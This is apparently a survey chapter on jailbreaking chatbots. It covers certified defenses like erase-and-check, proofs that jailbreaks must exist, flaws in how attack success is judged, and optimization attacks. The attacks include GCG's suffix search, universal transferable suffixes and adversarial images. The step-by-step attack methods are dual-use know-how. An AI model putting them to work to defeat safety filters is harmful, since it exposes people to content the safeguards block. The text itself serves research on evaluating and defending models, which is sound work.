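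For a chatbot, $C(x)$ contains every possible prompt, so the formula reduces to the rule about outputs that Rando and colleagues describe. $d_{\text{out}}$ is also hard to measure for text, since two replies can use different words and mean the same thing.

Image researchers could check their experiments by letting the attacker change an image without limit. The attack then has to succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If a defense appears to survive even this, it must be interfering with the attack algorithm, and the evaluation is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't transfer to chatbots. Automated attacks on text often fail even without a limit, because searching over discrete tokens is difficult, and people have still found jailbreaks that the algorithms missed. A failed attack alone therefore doesn't show whether the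 model is robust or the search was poor.

When Boreiko and colleagues set no perplexity limit, for example, GCG succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama 3 8B, while PRS succeeded on 95%. A researcher who had run only GCG would have called the model fairly safe. This is a serious weakness in the analogy, since robustness scores for image classifiers have been informative largely because the standard attacks can break any undefended model.

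### A certificate for added text

Proofs avoid this difficulty because they cover attacks that no one has thought of yet. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose a procedure called erase-and-check. It uses a safety filter, which is a separate model that labels a prompt harmful or safe. To protect against a suffix of at most 20 tokens, it works as follows:

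1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the question about cutting down a stop sign is 12 tokens long and the filter flags it. An attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish. After 20 deletions, only the original question remains, so the filter flags it and the procedure rejects the whole prompt. If the attacker appends only seven tokens, the original question reappears after the seventh deletion. The content of the suffix makes no difference, because the filter eventually checks the question without it.

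This takes only 21 runs of the filter, even though a vocabulary of just 10,000 tokens allows $10^{80}$ different suffixes of length 20. For a request $P$ drawn from a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests and a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}\big[\text{is-harmful}(P)\big].$$

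Both functions return 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", so the expectations are detection rates. Kumar and colleagues therefore only had to measure how often the filter recognizes harmful requests with no attack added. A filter built on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 it was tested on. Those numbers are also the certified detection rates under attack. This protection makes a difference, because a gradient-based attack with 12 added tokens reduced the detection rate of the DistilBERT filter alone to zero.

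The procedure also causes extra false alarms, because a safe prompt has to pass 21 checks and some of the shortened versions may look more harmful than the original. "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill" after a few deletions. With up to 20 deletions, the procedure still labeled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, which had seen shortened safe prompts in training. Kumar and colleagues could ignore attacks that make harmless prompts look harmful, since no one has much reason to attempt them. Certificates for image classifiers usually have to protect every label, so the jailbreak problem is easier in this respect.

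The guarantee does not cover rewording. If the attacker asks which saws go through a steel sign post, deleting words cannot recover the original question. The filter may still flag the new wording, but there is no proof that it will. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to text inserted in the middle of a request and to tokens scattered throughout it, but these extensions need much more computation. With DistilBERT, checking for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and checking for six took 28 seconds. All of these versions require the prompt to contain every word of the original request in order.

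The size of a change to a prompt is a poor guide to whether a proof like erase-and-check's can handle it. Two attacks that keep a prompt looking or sounding the same illustrate this. The invisible characters of Gao and colleagues add thousands of tokens but leave the request intact, so erase-and-check could in principle cover them with a few thousand runs of the filter, though nobody has shown that false alarms would stay low at that length. LatentBreak may change only a handful of words, but deleting tokens cannot undo those changes.

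Another, simpler way around the certificate is to send a request that the filter misses in its plain form. The certificate doesn't cover such requests, which make up 8% of the total with the Llama 2 filter. Gilmer and colleagues describe the same loophole for images as the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an input that the model already gets wrong. Someone who can phrase a question in many ways has many chances to find such an input.

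### A proof that jailbreaks exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approach the problem from the other side and prove that, under certain assumptions, a jailbreak must exist. They give every sentence a behavior score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

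$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the bad part's share before anyone has typed anything, and safety training makes it small. The proof needs three things to be true. The weight must be greater than zero. The bad part must have an expected score of at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Finally, the two parts must remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the bad part favors it over the good part by at least $\beta$ on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

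$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

In this argument, the prompt acts as evidence about which part of the model is producing the text. Sentences that are likely under the bad part and unlikely under the good part shift weight to the bad part, so the model's continuation becomes more like the bad part's. Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by 10, so that $\beta \approx 2.3$. Six sentences bring the odds to about even, and eight make them 100 to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about nine sentences. If the bad part were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only three more.

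Image research offers a partial precedent. Gilmer and colleagues recall a proof that, for one artificial dataset, a model with even a small error rate on ordinary inputs must also make errors on inputs close to typical ones. Attackers reliably found such errors even when the model failed on fewer than one input in 100 million. No one had shown the same tight relationship for real photographs. In both results, even when failures are rare, attackers can still find them.

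Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for a model with standing safety instructions, for a conversation, and for a system that generates several replies and returns the best-behaved one. In each case the attacker has to write more, but the attack is still possible. They also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad part. For one behavior, they estimated that the attacker would need about three sentences, which was close to what they observed, and a safety instruction delayed the bad behavior by roughly one sentence. The behaviors they tested were attitudes, such as being disagreeable, so the experiment doesn't show that dangerous instructions are as easy to obtain.

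How much the theorem proves depends mostly on the second assumption. Any model can be written as a mixture, but the theorem also requires one part of the mixture to misbehave after every prompt, which is a much stronger condition. If a model has at least an even chance of returning to good behavior after each bad sentence, the probability of $n$ bad sentences in a row is at most $2^{-n}$. A part that always misbehaves then can't keep a fixed positive weight, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also leaves out separate filters and covers only the next sentence of a reply, although Wolf and colleagues note that one could use longer units. The prompts it constructs are samples of bad behavior, which have little in common with ciphers or strings of gibberish. The theorem gives a good reason to doubt that making bad behavior rarer will be enough, but it doesn't prove that every chatbot can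 be jailbroken.

A newer proposal tries to measure how close a particular model is to failing. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, treat an attack as alignment toward the wrong goal. They score replies with an unsafe reward, $R_{\text{unsafe}}$, which is high for harmful replies, and define a model's "Safety-Net" as

$$\Delta_{\text{sn}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_{\text{unsafe}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_{\text{algo}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}].$$

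The first term is the score of a fully unsafe model. The second is the score of the best model an attacker could reach by starting from the safety-trained model and optimizing for harm. A small gap means that safety training did little to hinder the attacker. Strictly, though, the second term describes a model that someone has trained further, while a jailbreaker can only change the prompt.

They prove that the gap is no larger than the spread, across possible replies, of the difference between the unsafe reward and the reward used in safety training. Because this is an upper bound, a small value would prove that a model is vulnerable, but a large value would not prove it safe. Beetham and colleagues nevertheless treat a higher bound as better, and support this with an experiment. They generated ten additions to the prompt for each request and compared how strongly the best and worst of them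 encouraged an agreeable first word. Models with a larger difference, such as Llama 2 7B, tended to resist attacks better. But Pythia-7B also had a fairly large difference and was among the easier models to break, so a large difference is at best a rough sign of safety.

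## Scoring an attack without a correct label

A program can score an attack on an image classifier because the altered image keeps its original label. A chatbot's reply to a jailbreak has no such label. Someone has to read it and decide whether the model refused, whether the reply addresses the original request, whether it is accurate, and whether it could do any harm. Papers on jailbreaks usually reduce these judgments to an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decided that the attack worked.

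Sometimes the starting label is wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study counts an answer to this request as a safety failure, but answering it doesn't violate the companies' rules on any reasonable reading. Without any attack, chatbots had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests, depending on the model.

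### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest way to score an attack is to check the reply for phrases that models use when they refuse. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the phrases on their list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule and prints its list of 29 phrases, which includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", but also "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal".

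This rule produces errors in both directions. "I won't help with that" contains none of the phrases, so it would count as a successful attack, as would nearly all gibberish. A full list of tools for cutting down a stop sign would count as a failure if it ended with a warning that removing signs is illegal.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scoring method matters by testing eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests per model. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching counted 144 of its 150 attempts as successes (96.0%), which ranked it first. A language model that judged whether the replies were specific and convincing counted only 4 (2.7%), which ranked it last. In 31 of the 50 final replies from Vicuna, one of the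 three models, it had only translated the request back into English.

A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored the translation attack at 62.7% but scored an attack based on nested science-fiction stories at zero. The language-model judge gave the science-fiction attack 37.3%. The judges differ in more than strictness, so no single correction factor would reconcile their scores. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once and did not check the language-model judge against people, so its 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either.

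### What people are asked to judge

Researchers check automatic judges against human labels, which are expensive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) spent $2,500 on five labelers to get labels for 1,361 replies. Labelers may also lack the knowledge to judge a reply, since few people can tell a working weapon design from a plausible fake.

They also need a definition of success, and definitions differ. Souly and colleagues judged success by how useful a reply would be to an attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic judges, asked its labelers whether the model was willing to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. Both definitions are reasonable, since safety training is supposed to remove willingness and usefulness is closer to the actual danger. But success rates measured under different definitions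 can't be compared.

### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues built their judge, StrongREJECT, after trying to reproduce another team's report that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly's team got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies.

StrongREJECT gives a language model the original request, the reply and a set of scoring instructions. The model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

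$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. Any refusal gets 0. The formula does not test accuracy, so a confident, detailed falsehood can score well.

The human labels covered replies from four models to 17 jailbreaks. On the scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did on average, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated highly tended to get low ratings from people. The correlation was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

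Souly and colleagues suspected that phrase matching was so inaccurate because jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway, and to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

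### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to bring the correct label back. They made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers, in mathematics and biology, either by instructing them to refuse or by training them to. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

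$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}.$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before refusal training, and JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the request, the tax was as high as 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Some of that loss may come from rewrites that dropped details of the problem. Accuracy fell very little when the attack filled the prompt with examples of answered questions or simply told the model to answer, so the refusal training itself had not damaged the model's ability.

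They also tested refusals that a company had trained into its own model. They reworded math problems to be about bombs or drug dealing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. With PAIR, the model answered more than 99% of the time, but attacks on this model lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. Across the experiments, an attack's success rate did not reliably predict its tax, meaning how much it lowered accuracy.

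An attack that gets a model to answer nearly every question, but many of them incorrectly, would score almost perfectly under phrase matching. The title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* suggests that this loss of accuracy, the jailbreak tax, may be smaller now, although within the Llama 3.1 family a larger model did not lose less than a smaller one. Measuring the loss requires questions with checkable answers, so it estimates the damage to a model's reasoning without showing whether any particular harmful reply is correct.

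### Two audits of model judges

Language models now do most of the judging, and two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how well they do it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, from March, tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. The replies came from four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, answering 100 HarmBench requests. The study used plain requests and four attacks, including PAIR, GCG and Best-of-N, which retries a request with random changes to its characters up to 10,000 times. People labeled 6,642 replies, and a check of 90 labels found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

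The researchers labeled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. People agreed with the flag in 1,437 cases, or 22% by the paper's counts, although the paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. The researchers then selected 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges were right 57% of the time on average according to the text, and 53% according to a figure caption. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges did not help, and on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

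The paper attributes the judges' errors to changes in the text being judged. Attacks can distort a model's output, models write in different styles, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to assess than open violence. These effects also interact. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model. Distortion from attacks can't explain all the errors, because the judges also performed poorly without attacks.

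Mu found much better results in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September 2026), which compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one. The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 replies, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%.

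The second set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and leaves out refusals. JADES agreed with people on 95.2% of these replies, StrongREJECT on 93.0%, and JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single verdict, on 85.5%. Only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored 78%. More than a third of the replies that JailbreakBench flagged were false alarms.

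The HarmBench classifier does well in Mu's study but scores near chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, most likely because the two studies chose replies differently. Every reply in the latter had already convinced one judge, which removed the easy cases and left many that were likely to fool similar judges, so the classifier's score there doesn't estimate how often judges err on all replies. Mu's figures have a different weakness, because the team behind JADES also built JailbreakQR, and the team behind another of the six judges built JailMeter-Eva. The replies in Mu's study also come from models released in 2024 or earlier. An ordinary test with few tries per request probably resembles Mu's data more, while an attack that makes thousands of tries and keeps whatever the judge flags produces replies closer to those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

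### How small errors become large success rates

Even an accurate judge can greatly inflate a low success rate. Suppose a researcher tries an attack once on each of 1,000 requests, and it works on 50 of them, or 5%. The judge correctly flags 90% of the successes (45) and wrongly flags 10% of the failures (95), so the researcher reports 140 successes, or 14%. About two-thirds of these reported successes are false, even though the judge classified 90% of the replies correctly.

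Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly flags, the expected report is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Repeated tries make false alarms much more damaging, because most papers count a request as broken if the judge flags any reply to it. Suppose an attack makes 100 tries on a request and all of them fail. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of failures, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success is

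$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An attack that never works would then appear to succeed on 63% of requests. In practice, the inflation could be smaller, because replies to the same request resemble one another and errors are probably not independent. Image researchers can restart an attack many times without this problem, because comparing an output with a known label produces no false alarms.

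Repeated tries on a chatbot also find real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. Phrase matching counted at least one success for every request, and their language-model judge did so for 50% of them. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Phrase matching gave more than double the rate from that reading, but the model's refusals were also less reliable than a single try would suggest.

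Judge errors can change how attacks rank. In the main example in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest raw success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. This correction is rough because the judge may flag several replies to one request, which makes it more likely that at least one is harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for that reason.

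### Which comparisons survive

A ranking of two attacks survives judge errors if the judge has the same error rates on both, each attack gets the same number of tries, and the judge flags successes more often than failures. With one try per request, the formula gives

$$\text{ASR}_A - \text{ASR}_B = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(\alpha_A - \alpha_B).$$

With the judge from the first example, attacks that truly succeed 10% and 5% of the time would have measured success rates of 18% and 14%. The ranking is still correct, but the better attack no longer appears twice as successful.

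The same judge can miss successes and wrongly flag failures at different rates on two attacks, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one model, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The same can happen with two attacks on a single model, which would explain how phrase matching ranked attacks nearly backwards.

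Even if a judge's error rates differ between two attacks, a large gap in reported success rates can still show which attack succeeds more often, provided researchers have measured the judge on each attack's own replies. Suppose that, for every attack, the judge recognizes at least 90% of successes and wrongly flags at most 10% of failures. If the reported rate from single tries is $r$, the true rate lies between $(r - 0.1)/0.9$ and $r/0.9$, ignoring sampling error. An attack with a reported rate of 60% then has a true rate of at least about 56%, while one with a reported rate of 30% has a true rate of at most about 33%, so the first attack does succeed more often. With reported rates of 18% and 14%, the order could be reversed, because the first attack's true rate could be as low as about 9% and the second's as high as about 16%.

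Success rates still can't be compared fairly when attacks get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a study that reported 89% for one method and 31% for GCG, because the first method could choose from 392 replies per request while GCG got one. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 replies to each, with more randomness in its word choice. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries and a similar judge, so most of its apparent success may have come from asking repeatedly.

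## Experiments that search for jailbreaks by optimization

Projected gradient descent relies on small changes to color values, but an attacker working with text can only keep a token or replace it with a different one. A chatbot also has no wrong label to aim for. In 2023 researchers tried to apply the image methods to chatbots anyway. Their first attempt mostly failed on text and succeeded completely on pictures. A better search method for text followed later that year.

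### A target that a program can compute

Carlini and colleagues wanted chatbots to produce toxic words, but it is hard to compute a gradient for that goal directly. A program would have to generate the whole reply, one token at a time, before it could check for toxic words, and many different replies would count as successes. They therefore used a surrogate objective, which is an easily computed target that stands in for the attacker's real goal. If $S$ is the reply and $t$ is a short harmful phrase, they searched for a prompt that makes the first $j$ tokens of the reply match the phrase:

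$$S_{1:j} = t, \qquad j \ll |S|.$$

An optimizer can search for a prompt that makes the model open its reply with harmful text. This is a useful target because a reply that opens this way usually continues in the same way, and checking a prompt against it takes only one run of the model.

An image classifier's loss is close to the attacker's goal. If there are ten categories and the probability of "cat" falls below 10%, some other label must rank higher. A jailbreak search that optimizes for an opening phrase matches the attacker's goal less closely. In one case Vicuna, an open chatbot, produced the abusive words and then added that it was joking.

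The experiments covered GPT-2, an early model with no chat or safety training; LLaMA, which had no safety training; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful replies. Each test placed the attack in a harmless conversation and tried to make the model produce one to three toxic tokens. The attacker controlled only the user's message, and the chat software then added a marker to start the model's turn. Earlier researchers had let the attacker write right up to the start of the reply, which makes the attack much easier.

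Carlini and colleagues tried two existing attacks, each of which could add 30 tokens to the prompt. ARCA uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. GBDA represents the choice of each token as a set of probabilities, which ordinary gradient methods can adjust. When the added tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, while GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time. Both attacks did worse on all three models when the tokens came before the question.

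### Checking the attack on problems with known answers

The 8% success rate could mean that ordinary safety training is a good defense, or that the attack was too weak to find prompts that work. Image researchers can rule out a weak attack by removing the limit on how much the attacker can change the image. That check does not carry over to text, so Carlini and colleagues built test problems that they knew had solutions.

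GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama" after "Barack", for example, but it may close a bracket instead if one was opened just before the name. The researchers put up to a million token sequences in front of such a phrase, recorded what GPT-2 produced next, and made the rarest result the target. They set the difficulty so that the target had a probability of about one in a million. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target.

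The tests are designed so that brute force passes all of them. ARCA passed 11.1% and GBDA passed 3.1%. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, ARCA still passed only 30.6% and GBDA only 9.5%.

The targets were harmless words, and the tests used only GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. The results show that the failure of ARCA and GBDA was poor evidence of Vicuna's safety, but they don't directly show whether Vicuna had a weakness.

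Carlini and colleagues found evidence of a weakness by attacking vision-language models, which accept images along with text. In the models they attacked, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a connecting layer converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens. A program can compute gradients from the reply back to the pixels, so projected gradient descent works without modification. Starting from random noise and taking at most 500 steps, they made all four model versions they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. Two of the model families, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, contain Vicuna, which had withstood the text attacks.

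"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" conjectures that a better text attack might make aligned models misbehave, as the image attacks did. The image experiments showed that some input vectors cause misbehavior in the language model, and the test cases showed that current text attacks miss solutions known to exist. But an image can produce vectors that correspond to no token, so the harmful vectors may have no equivalent in text. The paper acknowledges that the conjecture is unproven.

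### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, supplied the better attack. Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, leaves the harmful request as it is and searches for a suffix to put after it. The surrogate objective is a reply that begins with "Sure, here is" and then restates the request. Writing $x_{1:n}$ for the prompt with its suffix and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the desired opening, the loss is

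$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big).$$

The loss is about 6.9 if the model gives the opening a probability of 0.001, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The opening restates the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone more likely just by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

To use gradients, the attack represents each token as a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary, in which the chosen token has a 1 and every other token a 0. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how the loss would change if any other token took that place. In an image attack such estimates are fairly accurate, because each step is small. Replacing a whole token is a large jump, so the estimate is often wrong, and GCG uses it only to make a shortlist:

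1. Begin with the request and a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient at each of the 20 positions and list the 256 most promising replacements for each.
3. Pick 512 of these single-token replacements at random.
4. Run the model on all 512 versions and compute the true loss of each.
5. Keep the version with the lowest loss and return to step 2. The experiments used 500 rounds.

GCG builds on two earlier methods. HotFlip, from 2017, made whichever single replacement the gradient ranked best, without running the model to check it. AutoPrompt, from 2020, ran the model on several candidates before choosing one, but considered replacements only at one position picked in advance. GCG considers replacements across all positions at once. In tests by Zou and colleagues, with the same number of model runs, GCG made Vicuna output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt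 did so in 25%.

GCG examines a tiny part of the space it searches. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token suffixes is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90},$$

while 500 rounds of 512 candidates test 256,000. Even a single round offers 640,000 possible one-token replacements, of which the gradient shortlists 5,120. The search can succeed only if working suffixes are common, or if the gradient and the checks lead toward them efficiently. The gap between GCG and AutoPrompt suggests that the way the search proceeds matters a good deal.

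On Vicuna, GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviors, with a separate suffix for each. AutoPrompt elicited 95 of the same 100, so GCG's better search can't account for most of the improvement over ARCA's 8%. The tasks also differed, because Carlini and colleagues required particular toxic words, whereas Zou and colleagues accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. A more convenient surrogate objective probably mattered as much as a better optimizer. On Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, GCG elicited 56 behaviors and AutoPrompt 45.

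Zou and colleagues suggest one reason nobody had done this earlier. People who attacked text classifiers had to keep the text close to the original so that its true label did not change, and adding a string of gibberish did not show that the classifier had failed. An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot has no such restriction. Researchers made progress here by dropping this condition, which is part of the narrow definition of an adversarial example.

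Unlike typical image perturbations, the resulting suffixes are also partly readable. Some contain fragments that resemble an instruction to begin the reply in the desired way, although the search started from arbitrary tokens. Others have less structure, so it is unclear how many suffixes work by giving the model something like an ordinary instruction.

### Suffixes that work on many requests

A universal attack is one addition to the input that works across many requests. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) explains that this makes an attack more dangerous because whoever finds the text can distribute it to people without technical knowledge or access to the model's weights. Universal attacks also often transfer to other models, so an attacker may be able to build one on a model of their own. The property was familiar from classic adversarial examples,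 since image researchers had already found universal perturbations.

Zou and colleagues built a universal suffix by searching for one that lowered the total loss over several requests. They began with a single request and added the next only once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A suffix trained on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama 2. On Llama 2, this was better than the 56% they got by optimizing a separate suffix for each request, even though each of those suffixes only had to work on one request. Training on several requests may steer the search toward a more general suffix.

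Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that some GCG suffixes generalize to many unseen instructions and others to far fewer. They also made the search produce suffixes that were, in some cases, up to five times as universal, without extra computation. An average success rate for GCG therefore depends partly on which suffixes a run happened to find.

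### Transfer to commercial chatbots

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that suffixes built on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. They built three suffixes on versions of the open chatbots Vicuna and Guanaco, made a fourth by joining the three, and tried them on 388 new requests. The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
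|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The paper's introduction summarizes these results as success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The table shows that the Claude figure applies only to Claude 2, and that the attacks succeeded much less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. Extra tries also raised the PaLM-2 figure, since the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt.

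Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in a sense an imitation of GPT-3.5. Image researchers had long known that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitation than between independent models, and Zou and colleagues offer this as a likely reason for the high success rate on GPT-3.5. If they are right, the table overstates how well suffixes transfer in general.

The search also showed signs of overfitting. Success against other models rose for roughly the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models did not get worse. The later suffixes probably exploited details of those particular models. A suffix with a lower loss can therefore work less well against other models.

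*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) challenges the claim of reliable transfer. In its experiments, GCG suffixes transferred to several open chatbots but not to Llama 2 or Gemma, which had gone through preference training. Suffixes did not transfer in either direction between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and there was little transfer to GPT-4. Even suffixes built on the preference-trained models did not consistently break those same models.

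This last finding is hard to reconcile with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported on Llama 2. The discrepancy may be partly because they tested whether a strong suffix exists, while the later study measured how reliably GCG finds one. The later study does not claim that transferable suffixes are impossible, and it recommends that researchers report results over a stated number of runs. Reliability matters less to an attacker, who needs only one good suffix. But a few successful suffixes are much weaker evidence that all chatbots share a weakness than consistent transfer would be.

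### Pictures that jailbreak a chatbot

Jailbreaks delivered through images are nearly literal adversarial examples. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of a panda and used projected gradient descent to change its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then paired the altered picture with 40 harmful instructions and read ten replies to each by hand.

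| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered, budget 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Text attack | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

With a budget of 16/255, the attack meets nearly all the conditions of the narrow definition. The change to the picture is small and bounded, and the written request stays the same, so a model that should have refused it before should still refuse it. The algorithm is also the one Mądry and colleagues used on image classifiers. The attack fits the definition less well in that MiniGPT-4 already complied with many requests when the picture was unaltered.

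The attack's effects went well beyond the 66 sentences used to build it. None of those sentences contained instructions for a crime, but the altered picture made the model more likely to produce such instructions. This surprised Qi and colleagues, who had taken the idea for their attack from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by adjusting its input instead of its weights. This change in general behavior has no obvious parallel in the misclassification of a panda as a gibbon, although universal perturbations come closer.

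For comparison, they tried to lower the same loss with 32 text tokens, the number that a picture takes up in MiniGPT-4. They used AutoPrompt's search method, which needed about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than the picture restricted to 16/255. On requests about violence and crime, the model complied less often with the text attack than with no attack. A picture offers far more possibilities to search, since a 224 by 224 pixel image has about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible versions, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 have only $10^{128}$.

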